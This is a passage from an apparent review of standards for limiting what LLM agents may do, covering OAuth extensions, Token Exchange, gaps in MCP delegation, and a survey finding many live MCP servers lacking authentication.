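Other bodies mostly offer guidance. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* reports that OWASP (a software security nonprofit), NIST and the Cloud Security Alliance emphasise least privilege and traceable actions. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, has an extension that lets an authorization include specific values, such as an amount. Sharma and colleagues explain that every value must be known in advance, so a task with many steps again requires approval of each call. Another IETF standard, Token Exchange, records on whose behalf an agent acts.

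Dantuluri and Sundi checked nine standards and techniques against eight requirements for safe delegation and found that none met all eight. They also found that MCP has no rule for reducing rights when one agent delegates to another. They based the ratings on their own reading of the specifications, and two of their tables are inconsistent on whether MCP supports revocation.

Servers often fail to meet even the existing rules. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live remote MCP servers in which more than 40% exposed tools without any authentication. All 119 OAuth servers tested in the survey had at least one flaw. A company that connects its assistant to such servers has to enforce each task's limits in its own software between the model and the tools.
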